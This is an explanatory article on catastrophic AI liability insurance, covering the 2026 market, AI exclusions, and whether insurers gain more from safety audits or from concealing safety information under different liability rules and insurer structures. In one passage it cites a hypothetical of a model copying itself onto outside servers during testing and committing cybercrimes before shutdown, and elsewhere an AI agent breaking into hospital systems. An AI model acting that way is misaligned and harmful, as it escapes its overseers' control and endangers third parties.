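# Catastrophic AI liability insurance: whether insurers verify or conceal safety information

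## Liability insurance and the cover AI developers can buy

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed. A factory owner buys it in case a boiler explodes and injures the neighbours, and a surgeon buys it against lawsuits from patients. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also buy it, but so far in amounts too small to cover a large accident. Catastrophic cover, meaning liability insurance for rare AI accidents or misuse with losses of roughly a billion dollars or more, barely exists.

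Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind deep learning, has called on governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear power. He expects insurers' scrutiny to push developers to spend more on safety, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers have influenced safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

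In those cases insurers saved money through harm reduction, paying out less because accidents became rarer or smaller. Insurers can also save money through liability avoidance, which makes claims harder to prove or win without reducing the harm. They need good safety information to reduce harm, but avoiding liability often means keeping that information from people who might sue.

### How a liability policy works

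The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year. In return, the insurer promises to pay damages and, under most liability policies, the legal costs of contesting them. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy. An exclusion removes a type of loss from cover, such as harm the policyholder intended.

Suppose a developer's policy has a $10 million deductible and a $300 million limit above it, and a court orders the developer to pay $500 million to the victims of an accident. The developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $300 million, and the developer pays the remaining $190 million.

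Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of their losses in exchange for part of the premium. This lets them sell larger policies than their own capital could support. Large policies also tend to be split into layers, where one insurer pays losses up to a set amount and the next pays losses above it. A broker hired by the buyer arranges these layers. The industry calls the total amount that all these companies are willing to cover for a risk "capacity."

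Policies also differ in what triggers cover. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the lawsuit comes. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, usually on condition that the act behind the claim came after an agreed date. If a developer releases a flawed model in 2026, the flaw injures people in 2027, and they sue in 2030, the 2027 insurer pays under an occurrence policy and the 2030 insurer pays under a claims-made policy. A claims-made insurer therefore has a strong reason to ask, before signing, what went wrong in earlier years. American general liability policies mostly use the occurrence trigger, while cyber, professional and directors' policies are mostly claims-made. Many claims-made policies also let the policyholder report an incident before anyone has sued, and the policy in force at the time of the report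 then covers a later claim from that incident.

Moral hazard means that people have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover might cut the last month of testing before a release, since the insurer would pay for any harm the testing would have prevented. Insurers use deductibles partly to limit this. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and has to charge both a price near the average. Careful developers find that price too high and leave, so the insurer is left with the careless ones. Both problems arise because buyers know more than sellers. CSIS draws on the economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz for the standard prediction that cover then shrinks or disappears.

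A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. For example, a company with $1 billion in assets might be able to cause $20 billion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save the victims $200 million on average, but it would save the company only $10 million, because the company cannot lose more than its $1 billion. A company that considers only its own finances would therefore not take the precaution.

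### The market in late 2026

Jean Eaglesham surveyed the market for the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, in an article that the Hindustan Times carried as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". CSIS puts the visible limit on cover for a single frontier developer in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, based mainly on a Financial Times report of October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That $300 million is less than a third of the smallest loss that would count as catastrophic.

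Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance and may gain from talk of a shortage. Anthropic, which does not sell insurance, gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its share listing, published in late October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company as saying that, after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to match the exposure. Anthropic also describes the market for AI-specific cover as "nascent and evolving", in a passage that the National Law Review reproduces, and says it may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms or at all.

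Lawyers tend to overstate risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly ever over one that it overstated. However, Anthropic's prospectus also states as fact that its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed in September 2025 to pay in *Bartz*, a copyright class action, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*. A copyright settlement is far from a catastrophe, and the shortfall could be due to exclusions rather than low limits, but it shows that an ordinary legal dispute can exceed a frontier developer's cover.

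Most of the thousands of businesses that use the developers' models have insurance policies written without AI in mind. The industry calls this "silent" cover because the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses. The parties find out whether a loss is covered when someone claims. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are covered silently, according to the Hindustan Times article. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, and co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI call such risks "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry reply that these warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies.

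The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of corporate insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded", according to CSIS. This need not contradict Aon's count, because many of those combinations pair a risk with a policy that was never meant to cover it. Patent infringement, for example, belongs only to specialist intellectual property policies. A risk can therefore be excluded from seven lines and still have silent cover under the eighth.

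Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, which the National Law Review describes. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation). A second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work, where a developer's own model would most naturally fall. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has proposed a broader exclusion for any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI.

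By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state, so the total presumably counts the same insurers many times. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited.

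The broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has told insurers that it will advise clients to leave any that impose them. Chubb is among the insurers that can exclude AI risks, but its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks the industry can handle AI much as it handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

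Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes from a CNBC report, so the new exclusions in general liability policies matter for catastrophes. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems and patients died, typically neither a cyber policy nor a general liability policy with the new exclusion would pay for the deaths. Policies written specially for AI fill some of the gap, but some cover only a model that the buyer has declared, used for the declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the buyer cannot explain. A frontier developer would struggle to meet either condition.

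*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is probably the best overview of what insurers offer. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They coded public statements, including marketing pages, and treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. The only threat they regard as new for insurers is that so many companies depend on the same few models. Insurance works by pooling losses that are unlikely to happen together, and a flaw in a widely used model could cause many losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has raised the same concern, saying that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

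Large developers therefore pay from their own funds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside some of the money it had raised from investors, and that Anthropic used internal resources for part of its settlement. Both have reportedly looked at captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent. They also shift losses to customers through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees of the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, and CSIS found comparable terms at other developers. Anthropic has warned investors that such caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" when autonomous agents cause the harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on Reuters.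 The caps also would not bind most victims of a catastrophe, because they would have no contract with the developer.

Anthropic could pay for a loss of a few billion dollars from its own funds. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could not cover a loss of several hundred billion, especially since it has also committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing, most of it under contracts it cannot cancel. A developer that covers its own losses also never has to satisfy an outside insurer about its safety practices.

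That may be why even small policies find buyers. Insurers sell them to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted it. Insurers often rely on simulated tests of a model's error rate, which the Hindustan Times article describes as a de facto audit, so the reassurance depends on the quality of those tests.

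### Who tells what to whom

Information about a developer's safety passes through many hands, and somebody can shorten it at each of them. The usual route looks like this.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Broker | Answers to application questions, past claims, accounts of safety practice |
| Broker | Insurer | The same material, arranged to win good terms |
| Insurer | Reinsurer | A summary, often of many policies at once |
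| Auditor or tester | Whoever hired them | Test results, weaknesses, advice |
| Developer | Insurer | Notice of claims and of incidents that may become claims |
| Developer and insurer | Defence lawyers | The fullest account of what happened |
| Developer | Regulator | Whatever the law demands, and anything the developer volunteers |
| Courts, regulators, developer | Public | Judgments, official reports, company statements |

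An insurer has to set a price before the policy begins, so it wants to learn as much as it can at low cost, but at present it learns little. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants in mid-2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. A developer has reasons both to share safety information and to withhold it, because evidence of good practice may lower its premium, evidence of trouble may raise it, and either can turn up later in a lawsuit.

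David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested in a social media post that if staff report a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. He meant this to give companies a stronger reason to follow the agreement. Nobody has yet tried it on a real claim, but an executive who took it seriously might prefer that staff put less in writing.

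After an accident, the insurer still needs the facts to estimate the claim, check the exclusions and set next year's premium. But by then it is usually also paying for the defence, so it shares the developer's interest in limiting what the victims can prove. The lawyers receive the fullest account, which may be kept from opponents by privilege, the legal protection for lawyers' communications and litigation work. Regulators, other insurers and the public are the last to receive information and generally receive the least.

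A week before signing a policy, an insurer would gladly pay to read an engineer's memo about a failed safety test, but a week after an accident, it may be paying lawyers to keep the same memo out of court. When does the insurer gain from knowing more, and when does it gain from others knowing less?

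## Deciding what is covered and under which liability rule

The answer depends on how the insurer can most cheaply lower what it expects to pay. For one policy over one year, the expected payout is roughly

p × q × min(H, L)

Here p is the chance of an accident during the year, q is the chance that the accident leads to a paid claim, H is the harm in dollars and L is the policy's limit. The last term is the smaller of H and L. The formula ignores the deductible and assumes the insurer pays a claim in full or not at all.

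Harm reduction lowers p or H, while liability avoidance lowers only q. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this difference a "wedge" between harm and liability. For example, a company that destroys records of its negligence reduces what it is likely to owe without making anyone safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from wider use of AI insurance, although he says the company did not fund the research.

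### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, q is 60%, H is $20 billion and L is $2 billion. The insurer's expected payout is then 1% × 60% × $2 billion, or $12 million a year.

The insurer could spend $3 million a year on safety audits that cut the chance of an accident to 0.7 percent. Its expected payout would fall by $3.6 million, for a net gain of $0.6 million, while expected harm to society would fall by $60 million a year. Alternatively, the insurer could spend $1 million on legal effort, such as hiring lawyers to advise the developer on what to write down and who may see it. If that cut q to 40 percent, the insurer would save $4 million, for a net gain of $3 million. Accidents would be as likely and as harmful as before, and fewer victims would receive compensation.

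The insurer therefore prefers the legal effort. It would not then add the audits, because with q at 40 percent they save only $2.4 million, which is less than they cost.

Under strict liability, victims no longer have to prove the developer was careless. Suppose this raises q to 95 percent, and the same legal effort can cut it only to 93 percent. The audits now save the insurer $5.7 million, while the legal effort costs $1 million and saves $0.4 million. The table adds the insurer's spending to its expected payout.

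| What the insurer pays for | Yearly cost to the insurer under negligence | Yearly cost to the insurer under strict liability | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.0 million | $19.0 million | $200 million |
| Audits | $11.4 million | $16.3 million | $140 million |
| Legal effort | $9.0 million | $19.6 million | $200 million |
| Both | $9.6 million | $17.0 million | $140 million |

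All of this spending comes before an accident. After one, p no longer matters, and cutting q from 60 to 40 percent is worth $400 million to the insurer, which is why its interest in the engineer's memo reverses. Under strict liability, cutting q from 95 to 93 percent is worth $40 million, so the insurer would still hire good lawyers but would have a tenth as much to gain from them.

The insurer also doesn't pay for harm above the limit. If better containment cut the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, society would save $100 million a year on average, but the insurer would save nothing because it would owe $2 billion either way.

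A developer that could pay the whole $20 billion would still owe $18 billion above the policy limit, so the audits would save it more than $20 million a year even after the legal effort had cut q to 40 percent. If it judged the risk correctly, it would run the audits without pressure from an insurer. The insurer's incentives matter most when the developer is judgment-proof or underestimates the risk.

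### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, made the case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they point out that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money saved when the customer avoids a loss. Competition also promotes safety, because an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it and offer a discount larger than the precaution's cost. They also think liability insurers are better placed than health insurers to make products safer. A product liability insurer asks a manufacturer about its designs, quality controls and sales, while a health insurer doesn't know which lawnmower its customer bought. They take this as an argument for strict liability, which puts the cost of accidents on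 the insurer that can help prevent them.

The Cato Institute article's most relevant evidence comes from workers' compensation, under which American employers must insure against workplace injuries and pay for them regardless of fault. The article says this system reduces injuries more than negligence suits or direct regulation do, and that experience rating (setting an employer's premium by its own claims record) has improved safety, especially at larger firms. But a large employer has injuries every year, so its insurer soon learns whether a precaution works. An insurer of AI catastrophes could build up a similar record only if catastrophes happened repeatedly.

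Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who call this view the "regulation thesis", think it is too optimistic. They don't count a deductible as a safety measure, because it only leaves part of the risk uninsured. They also point out that an insurer may not profit for long from making a customer safer. A competitor can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement, or the customer may decide it no longer needs insurance. Avraham and Porat (2023) report evidence in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers have a "net-negative" effect on loss prevention.

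Avraham and Porat go further, arguing that insurers often shift losses onto policyholders or victims instead of preventing them, for instance by unjustifiably denying cover. In the formula this also lowers q, although here the developer may have to pay the victims itself. They also argue that, over the long run, insurers as a group benefit from more risk than is good for society, because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has gone away. Their example is self-driving cars, which they expected to cut fatal accidents by 90 percent and shrink car insurance by 60 percent by 2050. Some commentators accuse insurers of trying to slow down the technology.

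The record is mixed, since car insurers also lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Avraham and Porat suspect that insurers back tort reform (laws that make it harder to sue or limit damages) partly because it keeps risk high. But a study cited by Trout found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on the American reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

For AI catastrophes, the claim about long-run risk is probably less worrying than the claim about shifting losses. Avraham and Porat make an exception for extreme losses that strike many policyholders at once, which insurers try to prevent because they could go bankrupt. However, an insurer can also protect itself with a low coverage limit or an exclusion, which does not improve safety.

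Employment insurance is a clear case of liability avoidance. *Legal Intermediaries* (Talesh, 2015) studied the policies that American employers buy against claims such as discrimination. In Trout's summary, it found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to promote the healthy workplace that the law was meant to bring about. Such claims often depend on what a manager wrote and why, so employers can cheaply reduce their liability by changing the paperwork. The comparison holds for AI accidents insofar as a negligence suit would also depend heavily on internal records. It is weaker on the size of the loss, since one employment claim does not threaten an insurer's survival.

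Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, predict that AI insurers will hire lawyers or require symbolic safeguards, because they have little data on AI incidents and no agreed list of safeguards that work. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers bring in lawyers early to shield information from later lawsuits. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied that this does happen, and that "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety", but that the right laws can change it.

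Trout (2025) argues that two conditions must hold for insurance to reduce harm below the level that lawsuits and market pressure would produce on their own, after allowing for moral hazard. First, something must already be making companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfidence. Second, insurers must have the means and the motive to correct that carelessness, which depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the amount of competition.

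On this account, insurers can add the most value in large accidents that hurt people who are not customers, because these people, unlike customers, cannot put pressure on a company by refusing to buy a product they know to be dangerous. Trout's AI example is a model that copies itself onto outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

He finds some support in studies of pollution insurance. For small, frequent pollution, insurance seems to have made matters worse or helped only slightly, but for catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it seems to have reduced harm. This is encouraging, though inspectors can tell whether a storage tank is sound, and nobody yet has an equally good test for a frontier model.

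### Limits, exclusions and legal costs

In the example, the $2 billion limit puts enough of the insurer's money at stake for it to consider audits. With a $300 million limit, the amount OpenAI reportedly secured in 2025, its expected payout under negligence would be only $1.8 million a year. Audits would save it $540,000 and the legal effort $600,000. Each would cost more than it saved, so the insurer would pay for neither. If audits were the only option, they would begin to cover their cost at a limit of about $1.7 billion under negligence and just over $1 billion under strict liability.

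These thresholds depend on the chosen numbers. If p were 3 percent and the audits cut it by the same proportion, they would pay for themselves under negligence at a limit of about $560 million. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But he expects that, without government intervention, insurers would not supply catastrophic AI cover much beyond $500 million. Insurers might therefore not offer limits high enough to make expensive audits worthwhile for them.

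For the insurer, an exclusion sets q to zero for one type of accident. An insurer that excludes biological attacks has no financial reason to ask how a developer tests whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Trout thinks insurers will exclude such attacks, and failures of critical infrastructure, whenever the law lets them. He proposes compulsory insurance, under a law that would name these perils, forbid insurers to exclude them, and require coverage limits of about $2 billion or more for the few frontier developers.

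He contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms. Under that rule, he expects insurers to sell small policies, investigate little and learn the risk from claims. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers could lose too much by waiting for claims, so he expects it to model how accidents could happen and to monitor its customers.

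A list of named perils covers only the dangers its drafters have thought of. Trout himself says that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, and badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. He suggests requiring insurers to search regularly for new threats, perhaps together with the government. The list would also need updating as models gain new abilities.

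Some policies count the cost of defending a lawsuit towards the limit. If the victims are certain to win more than the limit, each dollar spent on lawyers reduces the money available to the victims, and the insurer's total bill stays the same. That should make the insurer more willing to fight, but *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, says such policies often lead to earlier settlements in practice. An insurer that controls the defence and refuses a reasonable settlement within the limit may face a claim for acting in bad faith. A developer with the right to approve settlements may fight for longer to protect its reputation or avoid a bad precedent.

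The memo suggests making developers pay perhaps 10 to 20 percent of damages and defence costs after the deductible, with a grace period of two or three days so that cost doesn't delay urgent repairs. Paying a share would give developers more reason to prevent accidents. The incentive to conceal safety information would remain, because developers would also share the insurer's interest in defeating claims.

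### Strict and exclusive liability

Under negligence, a record of a failed or skipped safety test can decide a case, because it helps show that the developer took too little care. Even looking for problems can be risky. Avraham and Porat note that many insurers of company directors give no advice on preventing losses, because a director who knows about a risk may be easier to hold liable later. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages whether or not it knew about the risk, so it has less to lose by testing and recording the results. It may still want to hide evidence of reckless behaviour, because recklessness can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

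Trout recommends strict liability for AI catastrophes for this reason, citing the history of workplace safety. After American laws clearly assigned liability to employers in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working methods also changed a great deal over that period, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of insurers or of the liability rule.

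Under strict liability, victims must still prove that the developer's model caused the harm. This is usually easy with a factory injury, but may not be with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Strict liability would give the developer less reason to hide its safety tests, but more reason to hide, or never keep, the logs that show what its model did.

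This could reverse the result of the example. Suppose that difficulty proving causation limits q to 70 percent under strict liability, and that legal effort can cut it to 50 percent. The audits would cost $3 million and save the insurer $4.2 million, while the legal effort would cost $1 million and save $4 million, so the insurer would again choose the legal effort. Strict liability therefore works best with rules that require developers to keep usage records and to give victims access to them.

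California has put reporting ahead of liability. S.B. 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, but limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That amount is far too small to affect the calculations above. Schwarcz and Wolff think the state chose wisely, because reports would give insurers and governments data they lack. Trout welcomes the reporting duties but also wants clearer liability.

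Exclusive liability means that victims can claim from only one party, even if others contributed to the accident. The nuclear industry uses this rule, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes it for frontier developers in catastrophic cases. Otherwise, a developer's insurer can lower q by blaming the cloud provider or the business that deployed the model. Exclusive liability removes the benefit of spending money to shift blame. It also lets insurers concentrate their capacity on one policy instead of holding some back for several defendants in the same accident.

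Exclusive liability could also protect insurers that inspect. Courts can hold an insurer liable when it takes on serious safety work for a customer and does it badly, which discourages insurers from doing that work. But deployers and cloud providers would no longer risk paying damages for their own carelessness. Trout draws on research finding that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. Still, a business that gives an AI agent access to a power grid makes an important safety decision, and under exclusive liability another rule would have to give it a reason to be careful.

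### What a liability cap costs

A liability cap, unlike a policy limit, is a legal maximum on what the developer itself owes. If the law capped the developer's liability at $2 billion, the same as its insurance, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $18 billion of a $20 billion accident. Under the strict liability assumptions, the cap would relieve a solvent developer of expected damages of $171 million a year, nine times the insurer's expected payout. Neither the developer nor its insurer would then gain financially from containment that cut the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion.

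Trout wants a much higher cap, set well above what developers could pay. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so such a cap would take little from them. He also argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care, but he offers no measurements to support this judgment about how companies behave. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so a cap that was well above a developer's means in 2024 may not remain so for long.

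Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. This is true if developers must insure everything they could owe. But if they need only a $2 billion policy, the policy limit already keeps the premium down, and a $200 billion cap would hardly change it.

### A single insurer under negligence

Trout would like one specialised insurer to cover all the frontier developers, because no competitor could then benefit from the insurer's safety work. But he warns that a sole insurer could keep its payouts down by keeping the industry's normal practice undemanding, since courts in negligence cases tend to judge a company's care against that practice.

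Suppose one insurer covers five developers on the negligence terms in the example. One of them adopts a new testing method that cuts its chance of an accident to 0.7 percent, which saves the insurer $3.6 million a year. If courts start to treat the method as normal practice, the other four will look careless without it, and q for each might rise from 60 to 70 percent. That would cost the insurer $8 million a year, so it would prefer that the method did not spread. An insurer that covered only the safer developer would save the $3.6 million without risking the added cost.

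The sole insurer could instead require all five developers to use the method. At $3 million per developer, it would spend $15 million to save $18 million, but it would lose money if the method cost more than $3.6 million each. Trout expects such an insurer to bring laggards up to the industry's usual standard but perhaps not to raise that standard, and says it might even oppose developers who tried to. He adds that it may behave better when overall risk is very high, or when higher standards would make its losses more predictable.

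Trout also cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, including a study of housing insurance in Switzerland. Housing insurance pays owners for damage to their own buildings, however careful their neighbours were, so that study can't show how a sole liability insurer would behave under a negligence rule. Strict liability would remove the conflict, because the other four developers would owe the same damages whether or not the new method became normal practice.

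## Choosing who insures the risk

A single insurer for all the frontier developers is only one possible arrangement. Five kinds of insurer could cover catastrophic AI risk, and they differ in what they gain from finding out that a developer is dangerous.

- A stock insurer belongs to outside investors and competes for customers.
- A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, in this case the developers.
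- A pool is a group of insurers that share one kind of risk and sell cover for it through a single office. A government can make insurers join, make customers buy from it, or both.
- A captive has one customer, its parent company.
- Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens.

Suppose five developers like the one in the earlier example each have a $2 billion policy under a negligence rule, and a carrier spends $6 million developing a test that catches dangerous behaviour in models before release. The test costs almost nothing to run and cuts a developer's yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. The table shows how far expected payouts fall in the first year. The bond is smaller than the policies because a market in AI catastrophe bonds would probably start small.

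| Carrier | First-year fall in expected payouts | Who keeps the saving later |
|---|---|---|
| Stock insurer covering one developer | $3.6 million | Mostly the developer, once competitors offer it a lower premium |
| Mutual covering all five | $18 million | The developers, as owners |
| Pool covering all five | $18 million | The pool, until it or a regulator lowers premiums |
| Captive covering its parent | $3.6 million | The parent |
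| Investors in a $100 million bond for one developer | $0.18 million | The investors, until the bond ends |

### Why competitors take the benefit

Before the test exists, the stock insurer needs a premium of at least $12 million to cover its expected payout. Afterwards it needs only $8.4 million. A competitor that spent nothing on the test can then offer the safer developer a policy for a little over $8.4 million. The first insurer must match that price or lose the customer, and either way it has recovered only $3.6 million of the $6 million it spent. A pool or mutual covering all five developers would recover the full $6 million in four months.

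The stock insurer could try to keep the test secret to protect its investment, but then developers insured elsewhere would not learn about the danger. Competition can therefore lead an insurer to examine its own customers closely and tell nobody else what it finds.

Some precautions protect people other than the customer. An article from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the houses next door, but its owner has no reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street does count it, because it would also have to pay if the neighbours' houses burned. If ten insurers each cover a tenth of the street, most of the benefit from a precaution by one insurer's customer goes to the other nine insurers.

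Competing insurers can avoid this problem by paying for research together. Car insurers jointly fund a crash-test institute, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because the insurers have money at stake and need them to be accurate. But car insurers already had a large market, which nearly every state supports by requiring drivers to buy cover. Insurers of AI catastrophes would have to build a market and a shared laboratory at about the same time.

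Price competition also comes in cycles. Trout notes that when insurers compete hard for customers, pressure to charge too little may make them less willing to insist on precautions. They can demand more precautions when cover is scarce. A developer that shops around when prices are low may get a large policy with few questions asked.

### Captives

Because a captive insurer belongs to its parent company, a $2 billion claim that the captive pays costs the parent's shareholders $2 billion. The captive therefore gains exactly as much from preventing accidents as the parent does, and has no separate reason to check what the parent tells it.

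This would do little harm if developers judged their own risks correctly. But suppose a developer's managers believe the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent. A captive that shares their belief will expect to pay $1.2 million a year instead of $12 million, and will value the new test at only $360,000 a year. An outside insurer that estimated the risk at 1 percent would ask for at least ten times the premium, and the managers would have to pay it or explain why the estimate was wrong. Trout thinks captives would do little or nothing about overconfidence or the race for market share. Captives also need a good credit rating less than other insurers do, because they do not sell to the public.

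Companies also use captives for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding an outside insurer's profit margin, getting cover that fits their needs and buying reinsurance directly. They also have to share less information, which could be a large part of the attraction for a developer worried about what a future plaintiff might find.

Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captive insurers for risks such as cyberattacks and social media, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting. A captive could still face outside scrutiny if it passed most of its risk to a reinsurer, which would have its own money at stake and could refuse to sign until it had seen the evidence.

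### How members of a mutual police and shield each other

According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. Members get the savings from safety research, so they have less reason to fear losing those savings to a competitor. They also understand the technology better than outsiders, and a company may listen to its peers when it would ignore an insurance inspector.

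In a mutual of five equal developers, each pays a fifth of every claim, so a $2 billion claim against one costs each member $400 million. Based on the figures above, a member can expect to pay $9.6 million a year for accidents at the other four companies, which gives it good reason to ask how they test their models.

After an accident, however, all five members want the claim to fail. Legal work that cut the victims' chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent would be worth $80 million to each member. The other four may use the same training methods as the developer being sued. Their engineers might be the best witnesses on whether the industry knew of a danger, but honest testimony could cost their employers a share of this claim and lead to further claims. Under a negligence rule, members would also benefit from undemanding industry standards, as a sole insurer would.

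Because members of a mutual share losses, they have a reason to police each other before an accident and to shield each other afterwards. Strict liability would weaken the reason for shielding. Requiring the mutual to report serious findings to a regulator would also stop members from keeping those findings within the group.

How a mutual divides its costs also affects its members' incentive to be careful. If five members pay equally whatever their safety records, a careless one bears only a fifth of its own insured losses. ELINI, a mutual that covers the liabilities of European nuclear operators, decided in 2011 to link members' contributions to the results of site surveys. A developers' mutual would need a similar arrangement, and it would have to be able to charge a powerful member more or expel it.

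Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to make AI companies partly liable for each other's catastrophes, which might push them into forming a mutual. It points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and could buy ordinary insurance, so rivalry doesn't rule a mutual out. But an AI developer that reviewed a rival's safety tests might learn what the rival's next model can do, whereas a law firm can review how another handles conflicts of interest without learning much about its business. The mutual's own staff would probably have to do the reviews and keep the technical details from the other members.

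### Pools and the American nuclear insurers

American nuclear power is the longest test of these ideas. In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 placed liability on plant operators, required them to carry insurance and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their capacity in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

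American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of American insurance and reinsurance companies, is still the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If an accident costs more than ANI's policy covers, the operators of all the other reactors must help to pay, up to $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The operator of a well-run plant can owe as much as the operator of a badly run one, so every operator has a financial reason to care about safety at the worst-run plant.

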